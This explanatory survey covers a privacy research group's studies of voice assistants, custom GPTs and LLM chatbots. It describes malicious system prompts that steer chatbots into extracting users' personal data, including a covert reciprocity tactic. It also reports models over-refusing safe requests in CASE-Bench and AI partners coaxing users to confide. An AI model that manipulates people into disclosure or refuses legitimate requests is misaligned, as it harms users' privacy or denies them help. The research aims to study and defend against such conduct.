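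William Seymour was a researcher on SAIS, and Mark Coté had worked with Such on DADD. Seymour, Coté and Such recruited eight experts from universities, industry and public policy to find out what better verbal consent would require. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts rated 41 possible requirements for relevance, ease of implementation and usability. In a second round, they returned to the statements they had disagreed on, and the researchers then asked them follow-up questions individually.

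Seven requirements had strong support from the start. The consent request should come in a voice distinct from the app's, require a clear yes, and tell users how to withdraw consent and whether the app will track them. Users should be able to withdraw consent with a spoken command. Platforms should require a privacy policy from every app that uses verbal consent and regularly check that the link to it still works.

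The experts disagreed about how much Alexa should say. The purpose of collecting the data is relevant, but hearing it every time could be tiresome. They also pointed out that many of these requests are not really about consent. A taxi cannot come without an address, so Ride Hailer would probably rely on its contract with the customer as the legal basis for using the address. Asking "do you give permission?" then suggests a choice that the person does not have.

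Seymour and colleagues therefore recommend asking for consent only when people can refuse and still use the app. In other cases, the assistant should briefly say what data the app will use and how to stop. They also want users to make fewer decisions, and suggest using norms like those from the 2021 survey as defaults. These defaults conflict with the GDPR, because people who accept a general rule in advance do not yet know which companies will receive their data or why. The researchers would also give third parties more scope to consent for users, but they recognise that Amazon or Google would have a conflict of interest in that role.

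Finally, they recommend holding platforms accountable for the apps they offer. In an earlier case, researchers reported 246 problematic apps to Amazon, and about 40% still had problems a year later.

All of this is based on the opinions of eight experts, none of whom was a practising lawyer. The study did not test whether a second voice or a shorter notice helps users understand what they are agreeing to.

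### What the developers said

Abdi, Seymour, Ramokapane, Edu, Suarez-Tangil and Such next asked why so many voice apps handled privacy badly. Their study appeared at a security conference in 2024. They interviewed 30 developers, half professionals and half hobbyists, for about half an hour each. They used the first three interviews to refine the questions and drew their findings from the other 27.

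The developers knew they were responsible for their privacy policies, but they felt Amazon and Google had pushed the risk onto them and given them little help. None described writing a policy from scratch. "I found some really good privacy policies online and copied them," one said. Others used a template or linked to a client's existing policy, and nobody reported worrying about the consequences. This helps explain SkillVet's results, since a copied policy is unlikely to match what a particular app collects.

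Some developers did not think they were handling personal data. One reasoned that Alexa users had already given Amazon their email addresses. Professionals were more cautious and tried to collect as little data as possible, partly because it brought legal risk and asking for it drove users away. One said that barely 1% of users would link an account. For security, many relied on the company that hosted their app, often Amazon.

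Developers described the platforms' review process as slow and inconsistent. Reviewers in France might reject an app for one reason and reviewers in Mexico for another. One developer said that Amazon had objected to a feature after approving it about 20 times. The same developer said that Amazon had rejected an app under a newly added rule, and that a company owned by Amazon launched the same feature about six weeks later. Professional developers often had contacts inside Amazon who could speed up the process.

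Developers avoided review when they could. Adding a phrase that users can say to an app requires new approval, but changing the answers on the developer's server does not, and several developers designed their updates around this difference. They had ordinary commercial reasons, but a dishonest developer could use the same gap to add a question about personal data after approval.

Voice apps also earned little, and by one developer's account, Amazon's reward payments had fallen to about a thirtieth of their peak. Abdi and colleagues argue that low earnings tempt developers to find riskier ways to make money. They want regulators to make platforms recheck apps regularly. They also suggest that platforms host the apps' code themselves, so that the platforms can inspect it and notice changes.

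These are the developers' accounts, and the study included no interviews with Amazon or Google. Professionals believed that Amazon checks popular apps more strictly. If so, the worst privacy policies may belong to apps that hardly anyone uses, and SkillVet's percentages, which count every app equally, would overstate the effect on users.

### Assistants built on language models

The findings above describe the voice assistants available at the time. Google was already dropping its conversational voice apps when the developer study came out. Amazon has since introduced Alexa+, which uses generative AI. It launched in Japan in October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026), and is free for all Amazon Prime members, according to Hively's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026).

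Language models let people phrase requests more freely, but they can also expose more about a home. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) warns that assistants built on these models may reveal the state of a person's devices and daily routines such as exercise. In tests for *VoxSafeBench* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Pro leaked credentials in 23.9% of cases with text input and in over 81% with varied audio. A smaller model, Gemini-3-Flash, recognised 98% of these cases in clear English speech but still leaked the credentials in 88.8% of them. The tests covered only the models themselves, so they do not show how often a finished product such as Alexa+ would leak credentials.

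*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) applies contextual integrity to newer AI assistants and cites the 2021 survey. With these systems, Abdi and colleagues worried most about apps that get personal data simply by asking users for it. They expected language models to make it easier to produce natural conversation that draws out such data. Such, Zhan and Seymour later tested this possibility with malicious chatbots.

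## Language-model chatbots and the return to Valencia (2023 to 2026)

In 2023, Such returned to UPV as a part-time professor and VRAIN researcher while keeping his chair at King's. He left both posts in 2025 and joined CSIC as a research professor at INGENIO, according to HASP Lab's *people*. Some university pages still list the old posts, including *Human-centred AI Security, Ethics and Privacy*, INGENIO's undated notice for one of his talks.

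The HASP Lab, which he founded before the move, is now at INGENIO too. Xiao Zhan works there as a postdoctoral researcher on the safety and privacy of language models, and several of the lab's doctoral students are at King's. SPRINT, a project on security and privacy in AI systems, funds part of the lab's recent work. The project falls under an agreement between UPV and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and uses European Union recovery funds.

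### Chatbots that ask for personal data

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested how well a chatbot can draw personal data out of its users. Zhan wrote it with Juan Carlos Carrillo (a doctoral student at UPV), William Seymour and Such.

A chatbot's maker steers the language model with a system prompt, instructions that the user does not normally see. The team wrote three malicious system prompts and used a standard one for comparison. They ran each of the four on three freely downloadable models to make 12 chatbots.

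| Version | Instructions to the model | Personal data disclosed | How users reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chat normally | Almost none | Little false data |
| Direct | Keep asking for personal data | Most, level with benefit-offering | Less trust, more false data |
| Benefit-offering | Help with the request, then ask | Most, level with direct | Much as with direct |
| Reciprocal | Help, show empathy, tell a short story about someone else, promise confidentiality and ask | More than benign, less than the other two | Trust and false data much as with benign |

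The reciprocal version relies on disclosure reciprocity, as the agents in Such's thesis do, but a chatbot has no personal life to disclose.

The team recruited 600 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They kept 502 after removing those who failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or gave the same answer to everything. Each person talked to one randomly chosen chatbot about any topic they liked. The team first told participants only that the study was about their experience with the chatbot, then afterwards explained its full purpose and let them withdraw their data. A program searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, and its results matched well with those of a researcher who checked 60 of the conversations by hand.

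Over 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, compared with only 24% of those given a voluntary form. The form asked for the same kind of data and promised a more personalised chat in return. Over 80% of people answered every question the malicious chatbots asked, compared with 6% for the form.

Most of the data was fairly ordinary. People disclosed age, hobbies and country most often, followed by gender, nationality and job title, and disclosed health conditions and income less often. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that nine in ten people revealed something that could seriously harm them. Much of the gap between the malicious and benign chatbots may come simply from the malicious ones asking more, since in 85% of their conversations the benign ones rarely asked for personal data. The three malicious versions asked about equally often, so comparing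 them gives a better idea of what each strategy adds.

The direct and benefit-offering chatbots both collected significantly more items than the reciprocal one, although the abstract describes social strategies like reciprocity as "the most effective". These two chatbots also made people more suspicious. Participants found their questions less relevant and less justified, and more often reported giving them false or incomplete answers. One participant said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another wanted advice on changing jobs and had to repeat the question after the chatbot asked for a name and age.

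The team checked some of these reports against details Prolific held. Of the 40 participants shown to have given false data, 33 had talked to a direct or benefit-offering chatbot and only 4 to a reciprocal one. Zhan and colleagues later describe the reciprocal chatbots more precisely, as eliciting "less but more truthful data". The item counts include false answers, so they don't show which strategy would give an attacker the most true facts. Reciprocity has a clearer advantage for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

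The largest model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), collected more data than the 8-billion version or Mistral's 7-billion model. Participants more often felt that it asked for too much, but they did not trust it less or consider it riskier. It tended to ask several questions at once, whereas Mistral's model often stopped asking after the first two or three exchanges. Some of the difference in data collected therefore comes from how persistently each model followed its instructions.

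The participants were experienced at paid online studies and had used chatbots before, and each had only one conversation. They may have trusted a chatbot from a university more than one from a stranger. But many gave false answers about details that Prolific already had, which suggests that they treated the chatbot as an outsider. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the percentages may not apply to newer models, which converse more naturally but may refuse such instructions more often.

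Zhan and colleagues recommend teaching people about these tactics, but they do not want users to be solely responsible for protecting themselves. They suggest warnings that show people what they are disclosing, and software that stops them from sharing data inappropriate to the context. The reciprocal chatbot would be a hard case for such software, because a supportive conversation can look like an appropriate place to confide. The researchers also want platforms to audit the chatbots they host for this threat.

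The team decided not to publish the conversations, even though participants had agreed to the release of anonymised versions. A career history with enough dates and job changes could identify someone even without their name.

### Custom GPTs and the companies behind them

For several years, OpenAI let subscribers make custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, without programming. People had made more than three million by January 2024. As with voice apps, an outside developer's product appears inside a large company's service, and users may not know who gets their data.

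*Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators* (Ma, Maidhof and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 23 people in June and July 2024. Nine made GPTs for the public, eight had some experience of making them, and six had only used them. The interviewers asked each person where they thought the data went.

OpenAI keeps the conversations in a basic GPT, and the creator sees only their number and the overall rating. Thirteen people believed only OpenAI collected the data. Seven thought the creator collected it too, and three expected OpenAI to share it widely with partner companies. Several creators knew from experience that they could not read the conversations. One regretted this because the messages would have helped him improve his GPT, and another called it "a good thing".

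Other GPTs connect to outside services, such as a library or a calendar. The creator may then be able to extract data, including conversations, although users have to approve each action. One person thought an academic search tool would pass on only an article's title and summary, while others assumed the outside company could get everything, including their login details. OpenAI does not check the privacy practices of these services. It advises people to use only GPTs they trust, which is of little use to someone who does not know which company is involved.

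People responded by withholding personal details, looking more closely at a GPT's proposed actions, and leaving fewer traces of their use. Creators also worried that someone could reverse-engineer their GPT and take the specialist knowledge they had put into it.

The lab then examined 5,286 GPTs and the 44,102 data fields they could send to outside services in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026). About 35% of the fields could include sensitive or identifying information, and only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies fully disclosed this. SkillVet had found a much higher share for Alexa apps, but the two figures are not directly comparable because SkillVet started from the permissions an app requested, while the newer study started from the fields a GPT could fill. A GPT may also send less data than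 its fields allow.

OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs and tells creators to move to plugins, which also combine instructions, files and connected apps. The percentages describe a product that OpenAI is retiring, but plugins can still connect a conversation to an outside company.

### When a harmful-looking question is safe to answer

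Such's group had used contextual integrity to study which flows of data people accept. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to when a language model should answer a question that looks harmful. Safety tests often present the question alone and check whether the model refuses, which can encourage models to refuse reasonable requests. A question about how a poison works, for instance, might come from a toxicology student.

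The test takes 450 such questions from an earlier collection and gives each a safe context and an unsafe one, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, whereas earlier tests had mostly relied on a majority vote among a few. The published results cover seven language models, which judged the same combinations with a yes or no, with a score from 1 to 10, and through the probability the model gave to each answer.

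Context had a substantial effect on people's judgments, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Models often disagreed with people. Commercial models did so particularly in the safe contexts, which suggests that they were too cautious. Relaxing that caution is risky, however, because a real chatbot often has only the user's word for who is asking and why, while the test supplies this context with the question.

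### The interview studies of 2026

In January 2026, HASP Lab announced that CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had accepted five of the lab's papers. For one of them, *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 adults from Asia, Europe and North America and examined the platforms they used.

As people's relationships with AI partners became more intimate, they relaxed their limits on what they would reveal. Some said their AI partner had encouraged them to disclose personal details. They also worried that their conversations might be exposed. To protect themselves, some hid their own and other people's identities or kept the relationship separate from the rest of their digital lives. Such's thesis had treated intimacy as something two agents build by exchanging information. With an AI partner, the platform also stores what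 the person says, and the people who create characters or moderate content are also involved in the relationship.

Some people consulted their AI partners before deciding whether to take part in the study, and several then declined. The interviews may therefore leave out some of the people whose AI partners influence them most. Many minors volunteered, but the team excluded them for ethical reasons.

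In another of the CHI papers, *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. They recruited from states that ban abortion and states that allow it. The US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and prosecutors in some states might use digital records as evidence.

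Participants thought chatbots were riskier for privacy than search engines, period-tracking apps or doctors, mainly because chatbots collect so much information. Most accepted the risk because the answers were useful, but they were more careful about abortion and sometimes about sexually transmitted infections or sexual orientation. Few did anything to protect themselves beyond sharing less or deleting their data. Avoiding the word "abortion" may not be enough, because a chatbot can infer a pregnancy from questions about symptoms and menstrual cycles. Kaleva and colleagues recommend stronger legal protection and privacy features designed specifically for health questions.

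The lab also continued its work on smart homes. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, such as nannies and cleaners, who had AI-driven cameras or speakers around them both at work and at home. Some cameras also detect when a child cries or analyse a person's behaviour. A worker's profile may remain on an employer's device after the job ends.

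The workers had more control over devices in their own homes than at work, where they often had little say. Employment agencies made this worse because their contracts were vague, they trained workers poorly, and they tended to side with employers in disputes. He and his colleagues therefore treat the agencies themselves as a threat to privacy. This multi-party problem is harder than that of the group photo, because friends who disagree about a photo can negotiate, but a nanny who objects to a camera may lose her job.

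All three studies used small samples chosen for variety, so they can show what problems people have and how they deal with them, but not how common the problems are.

### Such's public views on AI

In *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025), UPV's announcement of the chatbot trial's results, Such said that it was "a human who makes AI behave maliciously" and that AI had not decided to manipulate anyone. He also stressed that this person does not need to know how to program, because written instructions are enough.

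His conclusion fits the trial, in which researchers wrote the malicious instructions and the chatbots without them seldom asked for data. But the trial did not test whether models misbehave without being told to, as some have in safety tests. A malicious maker does not explain those cases, although people still decided how to train the models and what to let them do.

It can also be hard to tell where a behaviour comes from. When an AI partner encourages someone to confide in it, the user usually has no way to find out whether the cause is the character's creator, the platform's design or something the model learned in training.

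According to the notice for his talk at INGENIO, Such planned to explain how attackers exploit AI models, how AI systems intrude on privacy and how bias can lead them to discriminate. The second half of the talk would cover using AI to protect people online, including by studying toxic language and echo chambers. HASP Lab also aims for AI that lets people "feel safe and in control", however much they know about the technology.

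Consumers can now buy agents that act through the user's own accounts, for example to send email or make purchases. An agent with access to someone's email could find much of the information that the chatbots in the trial had to ask for.
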